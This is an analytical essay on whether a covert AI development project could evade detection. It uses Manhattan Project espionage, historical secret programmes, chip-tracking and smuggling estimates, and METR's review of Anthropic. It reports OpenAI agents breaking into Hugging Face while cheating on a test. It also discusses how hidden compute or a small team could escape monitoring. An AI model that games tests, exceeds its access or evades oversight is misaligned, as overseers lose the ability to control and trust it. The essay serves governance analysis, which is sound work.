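The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came over with the British mission. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that Britain vouched for him and the Americans made no inquiries of their own. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, which proved the best of the three methods of purifying uranium that the Americans tried. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he sent the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb and explained why it needed an unusual design. Plutonium from a reactor tends to start splitting too early,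 so the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another, would fizzle. The bomb has to crush a ball of plutonium with explosives from all sides instead. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and did not know about the problem.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944, separately passed on the same design. A second source made an American hoax much less likely, which mattered to the Soviet scientists because they believed that Beria might have them shot if their first test failed. Among the other spies, Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sketched the moulds for the explosives. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, handed over samples of uranium. Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer, worked on the wiring of the bomb's trigger, but nobody has established what he gave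 away.

The project's officials did not know how much information they were losing. In their 1944 internal history, they were confident that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss, according to Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). Groves's security force tapped telephones and opened letters but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015). Even after Fuchs confessed in 1950, American codebreakers reported in an agency memo (AFSA, 1950) that the FBI had arrested every major figure in the ring, when Hall was still free. The public learned about Hall in the 1990s and about Seborer only in 2019.

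Secrecy sometimes protected the spies. Army intelligence discovered in 1944 that the chemist Clarence Hiskey was meeting a known Soviet agent. A trial would have exposed the project, so the Army called him up for military service and posted him to Alaska (Pruitt 2021, *8 Spies Who Leaked Atomic Bomb Intelligence to the Soviets*). In the early 1950s the FBI had to let Hall go because the only good evidence against him came from decoded Soviet messages, and using it in court would have revealed to Moscow that the Americans had broken the code.

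*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for the failure. Groves worried more about Congress discovering his budget than about Soviet agents, and he said after the war that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk, not disloyalty. The Army and the FBI shared responsibility for catching spies but did not get on. The project also needed the best physicists, and a good number of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. Only the friction between the Army and the FBI looks easy to fix. Any project that depends on rare talent has to either hire fewer experts or trust more of them.

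### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. According to the Carnegie Council (2010), the test shocked Western governments, which had thought a Soviet bomb was still several years away. The device was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

In 1951 the Joint Committee estimated that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reasoned that Soviet engineers could skip the many false starts the Americans had paid for, including two uranium processes they later abandoned. FAS has cited estimates of about two years. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. By these estimates, spying shortened the Soviet Union's delay by between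 a quarter and two fifths.

Michael Gordin, another historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that the stolen data saved any time. He argues that Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously that the checking may have taken as long as the original research would have. He accepts, however, that the data spared them a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway, arguing that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but calls his estimate of two to three years a subjective guess.

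Holloway's interview contains some evidence for Gordin's side. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that the 100 tons its scientists discovered in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the first production reactor broke down and stood idle for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947. Stolen designs could not speed up the programme while it waited for plutonium, but from the start of the crash programme they helped the Soviet engineers decide early which factories to build.

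Some of the information most useful to the Soviets was public. Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, and within days the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project meant to define what its former employees could discuss. Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

### Other secret programmes

The Manhattan Project is a single, unusual case, so the table adds six more and shows which groups each programme did and did not deceive. Staff numbers for several programmes are rough, and the dates depend on what counts as the start.

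| Programme | Staff | Hidden from | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at peak | American public, Germany, Japan; not the Soviet Union | 3 (1942–45) | The United States announced it after Hiroshima |
| Soviet bomb project | Over 600,000 in 1951 | United States, which knew of the project but not its progress | 4 (1945–49) | American aircraft collected dust from the first test |
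| Bletchley Park, Britain | About 9,000 in 1945 | Germany, the public; not the Soviet Union | 5 from Germany, about 34 from the public | A former officer's memoir in 1974 |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | Over 30,000 | Western governments, which had suspicions | 16 (1973–89) | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 7,000 | Inspectors and most foreign intelligence | 10 (1981–91) | Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors |
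| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Unknown | Israel, United States | About 6 (2001–07) | Israel obtained photographs from inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | Unknown | Inspectors; Western agencies for less time | 2 to 3 (to 2009) | The United States, Britain and France exposed it |

Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German military messages, has the best reputation for secrecy of these projects. German officers investigated several times whether the enemy had broken their codes and decided each time that this was practically impossible. After the war, thousands of staff said nothing for decades, even to their families. But Cairncross, who also gave the Soviet Union another of Britain's greatest wartime secrets, worked there in 1942 and 1943 and sent decoded messages to Moscow.

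Biopreparat is the strongest example of long concealment in peacetime. The Soviet government set it up in 1973, a year after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, and disguised it as a civilian medical and agricultural enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who later moved to the United States, put its staff at 30,000. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials accused the Soviet Union of making biological weapons, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the argument went on for over a decade. Western governments had grounds for suspicion for ten years but lacked the evidence they needed to act. They learned how large the programme was when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

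After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein moved Iraq's nuclear weapons programme into secret and expanded it from about 400 people to 7,000, according to Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on it and later defected. International inspectors visited the main nuclear site twice a year and reported nothing wrong with the material that Iraq had declared. Iraq was enriching uranium with large magnets, a Manhattan Project method that the Americans had abandoned as wasteful, and few foreign analysts were looking for it. Iraq had not yet completed a bomb when inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets out of a military base in June 1991, after the Gulf War.

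The Syrian and Iranian sites were smaller, and foreign intelligence found both before they were producing anything. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building, at Al Kibar, on satellite images but could not tell what it was. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside that showed a reactor, and it bombed the building that September. Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and told inspectors about it in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. American officials said they had been following the work for years. An exile group had already exposed a larger Iranian enrichment plant, at Natanz, in 2002.

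Two programmes in the table, Biopreparat and Iraq's, stayed hidden from hostile intelligence services for ten years or more. Each belonged to a dictatorship that could imprison or kill anyone who talked. Foreigners knew that both countries had the scientists and some interest in such weapons, but the governments concealed the scale and methods of the work. No programme in the table with more than 10,000 staff kept its existence secret from its main rival for a decade without arousing suspicion.

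### Programmes that nobody found

All of these programmes eventually became public, which makes the sample misleading. If a large number of hidden programmes each had a 10 per cent chance of exposure every year, they would stay secret for ten years on average. A historian looking back 20 years after they began would know of about 88 per cent of them, and those would have stayed secret for an average of only seven years. The historian would underestimate how long secrets last because the other 12 per cent would still be hidden.

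South Africa's nuclear weapons programme shows how a secret project could be missing from the historical record. The country built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, and nobody outside the government could be sure of either fact until President F. W. de Klerk announced both in 1993. Foreign governments had been suspicious since 1977, when Soviet reconnaissance spotted a test site in the Kalahari. But without de Klerk's announcement, historians might still disagree about whether the bombs had existed.

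The sample also leaves out failures, since a project that newspapers exposed within a month would be unlikely to appear in a list of secret projects. The table may also overstate how long some programmes deceived their rivals, because intelligence agencies often keep their discoveries to themselves, as Western agencies did with Fordow. Both problems make secrecy look more durable than it is. The absence of undiscovered programmes from the sample has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

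Few programmes with 100,000 workers from the 1940s to the 1970s probably remain unknown, because half a century later an effort of that size would have left pension claims, contracts, polluted ground and memoirs. A programme with a few hundred workers could still be unknown, and so could a larger one that began ten years ago. The historical record is therefore a reasonable guide to secret projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but a poor guide to the small team of skilled researchers that Bostrom had in mind.

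### What the war made easier

Much of the Manhattan Project's secrecy depended on the war. According to the official history, people kept quiet mostly out of patriotism and loyalty to the troops, though they also faced the threat of punishment. Newspaper editors cooperated for similar reasons. Fear of Germany, which many of the scientists wrongly believed was ahead, also motivated them. Martin and Halina add in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that emigration from Europe in the 1930s had brought many of the world's best physicists to the United States, where the government could put them to work on one goal under military discipline. AI experts, by contrast, are spread across competing companies.

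The war also helped hide the project. The United States spent about 300 billion dollars on the war, and the bomb was less than 1 per cent of that. Peter Solem, a reader of Wellerstein's article, pointed out that a German spy who heard about Los Alamos would have had no reason to single it out, because the country was full of secret work on radar, rockets, codes and chemical weapons. In peacetime, a government would have to hide the same factories and missing experts with much less going on around them.

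A government could try to recreate some of these conditions by declaring an emergency, and Biopreparat suggests that a sufficiently repressive state doesn't need one. But any government would now have to keep the project secret despite technology that didn't exist in the 1940s. Germany had no practical way to photograph Oak Ridge in 1944, while commercial satellites now photograph most of the world's large building sites. Workers also carry cameras and publish their employment histories online.

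## Could the chips and data centres be hidden?

The modern equivalent of Oak Ridge would be a data centre full of AI chips, and a project that wanted to keep up with the leading developers would have far more to hide than Groves did. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, which is about 36 billion today because American consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for the year, roughly 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, with much of it going to data centres for AI.

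Electricity use is harder to hide than spending, which a government can conceal in a budget, as Roosevelt did. Nvidia's H100, which became the standard AI chip after its introduction in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,300 watts with its share of the server, network and cooling. A hundred thousand H100s need about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips by 2025 and cost billions of dollars each. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, by Epoch AI's ranking, was Elon Musk's xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

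A national project that pooled America's AI chips would be larger still. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that it would have the computing power of about 27 million H100 chips. That many H100s would need about 35,000 megawatts, as much as 37 sites the size of Colossus 2. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, but even a quarter of that power would take nine such sites. A project that wants to hide its chips has to use a small fraction of that computing power.

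### How a rival would look for them

A rival would probably start with sales records, because so few companies can make the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well inspectors could enforce an international limit on AI. They point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that sits beside them, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Known factories therefore make nearly all of these chips and sell them to known buyers.

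China is a partial exception, because its own factories make AI chips that never appear in American or Taiwanese records, though they don't make many. China still can't make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs, according to a paper by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and American officials put Huawei's output in 2025 at no more than about 200,000 advanced chips.

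Sales records show who bought a chip, but often not where the buyer installed it. Satellites can help find the building, and the best clue is its cooling equipment, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. By Koopmanschap and Barten's round figures, 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Such a building needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which would look odd on anything so small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Smaller data centres are harder to spot, because a site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

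The evidence that satellite images can be used to find data centres above 10 megawatts comes mainly from one image-recognition program, written by Joshua Clymer. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. Four sites are very few to base a limit on, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The work a project could do at a site of each size matters as much as whether anyone would notice the site. The largest known training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the table assumes it achieves half that in practice.

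| H100s at one site | What shows from outside | Time to repeat a leading training run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | About 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or very large chillers | About 3 years |
| 100,000 | The same on a far larger scale, with a power supply to match | About 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders would probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner didn't try to hide it. If the owner did try, they say, nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A project could also spread its chips over several smaller sites, since developers are learning to train one model across sites. Counting chips is therefore more reliable than looking for buildings.

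Electricity records would also help, but mainly inside the rival's own territory. Most buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. An investigator could check a list of that length, but only with help from the power companies, which a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to order.

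Public documents can also reveal data centres, but much of this paperwork would be secret in a closed country. Epoch AI's researchers look for American data centres with land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and aerial pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and the researchers found those too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that public lists of data centres vary in accuracy and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

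That leaves informants, who exposed Biopreparat when other methods had produced only suspicion. Small sites have fewer employees who could talk, and they generate fewer permits, invoices and complaints from neighbours. Outsiders can't tell how well intelligence agencies do when they combine all these methods. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation, which suggests it considers their current ability inadequate.

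### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on how many chips the largest hidden cluster could contain.

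The limit is generous in assuming that one owner holds all the missing chips. More likely, thousands of universities, small companies and resellers each have a few. But the limit could also be too low, because it depends on a judgement that most of the 4.5 million chips are traceable, which nobody has yet confirmed by tracing them. It also counts chips rather than computing power, and newer chips are more powerful than an H100. In one smuggling case, about 80,000 chips had the computing power of 141,000 H100s. At that ratio, a million missing chips would equal nearly 1.8 million H100s in computing power.

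The records can also list the wrong owner. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 or so went elsewhere, a list based on sales would still show them as Megaspeed's. Finding the gap required a count of the chips on site as well as sales records.

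Even correct records rarely include an address. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its data set includes only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to hide, but a hidden site is harder to spot because outsiders haven't catalogued them.

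### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can go unrecorded. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese buyers have paid smugglers to bring them in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power, 3 per cent of the world's, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

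Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first began with chips that had disappeared outside China. Indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, went missing or were on their way to China. Two cases account for nine tenths of the computing power. One is Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, which builds servers, of selling 2.5 billion dollars' worth of equipment to a front company that sent it on to China. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court. Epoch AI assumed investigators had discovered between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling, with a middle value of 25 per cent. After allowing for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it got a middle estimate of 530,000.

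The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell, which it put at about 200 to 12,000 a year, and added some for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its middle estimate was 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses about what reporters and investigators missed. Epoch AI took its detection rate partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate also fits with two others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its second method on CNAS's, so the agreement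 is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

Smugglers supplying the Chinese market have so far sold chips in far smaller orders than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that would match a leading developer's whole stock. One seller told reporters that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The larger orders that CNAS (2025) describes include one of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A hidden project's order for 660,000 would be hundreds of times that size, and people in the trade would wonder who was buying.

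Smuggling has also left many traces. The chips in public allegations amount to more than 40 per cent of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the total smuggled, and at least some of the evidence came out within a year of the shipments. Smuggled chips also may not be hidden once they arrive. The buyer has to deceive Nvidia and the American government about where the chips are going, but may then install them in a data centre that anyone can see in satellite images.

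Legal sales are becoming another source of uncertainty. The United States now licenses sales to China of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that compliance with the licence conditions is hard to check once the chips are in China. A state project would not need to smuggle chips if it could take ones that companies had bought legally for other purposes.

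### What one hidden project could do with them

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast a hidden project could go. The estimate is part of a scenario, released in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

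The estimate assumes that this agreement is in force. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains how the agreement would work. Chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, with inspectors from both countries watching. The two governments would trace existing chips through company records and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The group expects them to find about 98.5 per cent of the chips, so it must also consider what somebody could do with the rest.

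Its supplement on covert projects considers what would happen if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement. If both sides are competent, China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The group is 80 per cent confident that the true figure lies in this range. In the branch of the scenario that follows such a project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, a ratio of 1 to 400. About half of the 200 million are used for AI research and most of the rest serve customers, so the ratio in research is 1 to 200.

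A ratio of 1 to 200 slows the project by less than a factor of 200, because its researchers can think as hard as anyone else's and choose their experiments more carefully. One reader estimates that the scenario's covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The agreement stops open development in early 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence, so the covert project would need roughly fourteen years to do what they could have done in one.

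Forethought's formula for the compute bottleneck gives a rough check. If the hidden project has as much research talent as its rivals but one two-hundredth of their chips, and ρ is zero, it moves about 14 times more slowly than they do (the square root of 200). The formula isn't the AI Futures Project's own model, and it overstates the hidden project's pace, because the project's AI researchers would have to run on the same scarce chips. But it shows how much the result depends on the number of chips China manages to divert.

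| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 200 million | Time to do one year's work, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1 per cent | 22 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25 per cent | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75 per cent | 8 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4 per cent | 6 years |

Readers of the scenario have argued about the number of chips because a project with 500,000 would miss a ten-year deadline and one with 1.5 million would meet it. One reader pointed out that the supplement's middle estimate is 1.5 million, three times what the covert project has in the story. A member of the group replied that this estimate doesn't yet allow for detection. The reader objected that, according to the supplement, China could get this many chips without leaving clear evidence. Both could be right if China can get the chips unnoticed but the project might still be discovered during the years it uses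 them. In that case, the middle estimate is a fair guide to how fast an undetected project could go.

The smuggling figures also suggest that the supplement's range may be too low. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, their share was more than twice the top of that range, 1.4 per cent. This is partly because the supplement counts only chips that one project could collect without being caught, while the smuggled chips went to many buyers and led to several indictments. But the supplement also assumes that the American government would enforce the rules much better than it did in 2024 and 2025. Without that improvement, one project's share could be several times larger.

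Chip wear is a problem for the hidden project. One reader of the scenario guessed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use and asked how the project would replace them once inspectors controlled the factories. If every chip ran perfectly for five years and then stopped, the project would get just over a third of the computing it would need for fourteen years of work. The guess may be too pessimistic, since failure rates depend on workload and cooling. Still, wear matters much more for a fourteen-year project than for a six-year one, so it adds to the advantage of starting with a large stock.

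Better algorithms could help the hidden project more than extra chips. Under the proposed agreement, developers would publish nearly all their research so that governments and outside scientists could check it, but a hidden project could read it too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines a breakthrough that lets AI systems keep learning while people use them, and says publishing it would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. If a published method made each chip ten times as useful for research, the formula's estimate would fall from fourteen years to about four and a half.

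The AI Futures Project's answer to this objection is that the agreement would hold back new algorithms and let open developers improve mainly by adding chips, because algorithms spread to hidden projects and chips don't. This protects the estimate only as long as the restriction works. Another reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the methods others had agreed not to pursue. The group's answer has to be that a project with so few chips would be slow to find them. The data on training efficiency in large and small models also suggested that some advances show a benefit only in large models, though nobody knows how many of the important advances are of this kind.

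All these times assume that nobody finds the project. The group thinks that inspectors would very probably find one with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology. It is more confident that inspectors would have found any such project by 2040, because it expects them to have reliable lie detectors and better ways of checking what AI chips are doing by then. Lie detectors of that quality don't exist yet, so it is safer to estimate the risk of discovery without them. Even if that risk were only 10 per cent a year, a fourteen-year project would have a 23 per cent chance of staying hidden to the end, and an eight-year project would have a 43 per cent chance.

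### If there is no agreement

No such agreement exists. The people who proposed it give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Without one, a hidden project would get chips more easily. Inspectors would not be visiting factories, and a government could buy through ordinary companies for years before anyone had a reason to ask where the chips had gone.

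But without an agreement to wait, the hidden project's rivals would keep working too. The covert project in the scenario has more than ten years because everyone else has agreed to wait. If the open developers kept going with 200 times as many research chips, the formula implies that the hidden project would do less than a year's worth of their work in ten years. Even if it stayed hidden the whole time, several companies might have reached superintelligence long before the ten years were up. Kokotajlo makes a similar point even about a world with an agreement, where he thinks a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

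More efficient training would make a project easier to hide, but would still leave it behind developers with far more chips. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a system that takes a million chips to train today will take 10,000 in a little over four years, which is few enough for a well-hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this trend to make the search for hidden data centres fail before any other part of enforcement does. By the time 10,000 chips are enough, however, a developer with a million will have had the same system for about four years and will have moved on to something better.

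The exception is a project that finds a much more efficient method and keeps it secret. If the method made each chip a thousand times as useful, 10,000 chips would do the work of 10 million. This is close to Bostrom's scenario of a small team that finds the last missing insight, and satellites and sales records would do little to expose it. The project would have to discover something that tens of thousands of researchers with far more chips had missed, then reach superintelligence before any of them caught up.

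A developer that already owns large data centres could train a model in secret without hiding them. Outsiders know where its chips are, who paid for them and how much electricity they use, but they can't tell from this whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training an undisclosed model.

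## Could a developer hide what runs inside a known data centre?

As long as no agreement limits computing, a known developer would need to hide only how capable its newest models are and how quickly they are improving.

Research leaves far less evidence than construction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could detect violations of an international ban on such research. It cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The benefits of other ideas show up only in large experiments, but a company with a large data centre can run those too.

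The people who can advance AI are easier to watch, since there are probably only tens of thousands of them. Watching them stops helping if AI systems take over the research. Scher points out that a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts.

### The case for a secret intelligence explosion

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Companies now release their best models fairly quickly because customers and investors reward them for it. But a model that can do AI research might be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product. Announcing the model would encourage competitors to race harder and show foreign spies what to steal. The news could also alarm the public, and the company's own government might slow the work down or take it over.

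A government might want secrecy too, since large military projects are usually secret. But a company that hides its progress from its government has to do without that government's money and protection.

The usual objection is that hundreds or thousands of staff would know what was running. The essay responds that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the building or contact a journalist.

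A developer's chance of keeping the secret depends heavily on the size of the team. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, whatever the others do. With 1,000 people, somebody will almost certainly expose it within a year. With 50, the secret has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a year, about an even chance of lasting the 17 months in which, by Chan and colleagues' calculation, research could speed up tenfold, and a less than 1 per cent chance of lasting ten years. On these made-up but not absurd numbers, a small team could hide the intelligence explosion itself but not a decade of work leading up to it.

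AI workers may also be worse at keeping secrets than the essay assumes. Even if they never talk to a journalist, they could expose a secret project by breaking into other companies' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

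The essay also considers whether a developer could manage without customers, whose use of a model may help to improve it. It argues that the company would care less about consumers once its models were mainly doing research, and that it could keep selling weaker models. This argument is more convincing for programming and mathematics, where a model can learn from its own checked attempts, than for work whose results only customers can judge.

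Foreign intelligence agencies, especially China's, might discover the project anyway, which would give a government less reason to insist on secrecy. The essay doesn't answer this directly, though it says fear of theft would lead companies to tighten security. But its main concern is that the public and most of the government would be left out of the decisions, which could happen even if China knew. In the early 1940s, for example, the Soviet government knew about the atomic bomb project while most of Congress did not.

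For a known developer, the weakest objection is that electricity use would reveal the project. Most of the construction would be finished before the intelligence explosion began, so satellite images would show little change. Outsiders might try to calculate whether a company had far more computing power than its public models could need. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work, because they don't know how much computing each model uses or how many people use it.

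Investors are the remaining difficulty. The essay's guess at the cost of an intelligence explosion runs from 70 million to 2 trillion dollars, with 10 to 100 billion as the main case. Private companies have spent or raised sums in that main range before. The Gorgon gas project in Australia cost 54 billion dollars, and OpenAI raised 40 billion in 2025. A secretive company could also give a few rich clients, such as trading firms, limited access to its best models before release, but each client would be another outsider who knows what the models can do.

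One reader of the essay thought that the evidence so far counted against secrecy, and that progress would be too gradual and too competitive for one company to surprise outsiders. The author replied that progress can be gradual inside a company but look sudden from outside. If a company keeps releasing models at the same intervals while its research speeds up, each release is a bigger jump than the last.

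### Would anyone believe a whistleblower?

The essay's author doubts that many people would take an AI researcher seriously if they announced online that the intelligence explosion had begun, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A report that a model had caused real harm might be taken more seriously. Pointing to enormous data centres would achieve little, since companies are building those anyway. If the explosion took only a few months, it could be over before the public had made up its mind.

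One response in the comments was that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own, internal papers describing the breakthrough, or a lot of internal correspondence. Another was that a steady supply of fake leaks would make a real one harder to believe. The author became somewhat more optimistic after this exchange and suggested that potential whistleblowers decide in advance what evidence would justify speaking out and whom they would contact.

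A rival government, unlike the public, can compare an employee's account with its other intelligence, as Britain could when Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat after a decade of Western suspicion. Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find a covert AI project.

### What Anthropic revealed in 2026

METR's study of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much a developer can keep to itself. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that the models' test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most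 important stages of training by itself, so humans still directed the research, which was faster but some way short of an intelligence explosion.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing even that much. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had not released, and according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, all three were better than anything the public had seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, concedes that someone with only the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

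Anthropic's employees had a very different impression. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A whistleblower relying on personal experience could therefore have badly overstated how fast the company was moving.

The first of the three unreleased models finished training in July, and the public learned about it in November. At twice the old pace of progress, a four-month delay hides advances that used to take eight months, and at ten times the old pace it would hide advances that used to take more than three years. The gap between a company's private and public models could therefore become very large without the company becoming more secretive.

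Anthropic has also told the public less than it knew about how fast it was progressing. It has promised extra security and monitoring once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up below that threshold. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

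METR read both versions and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

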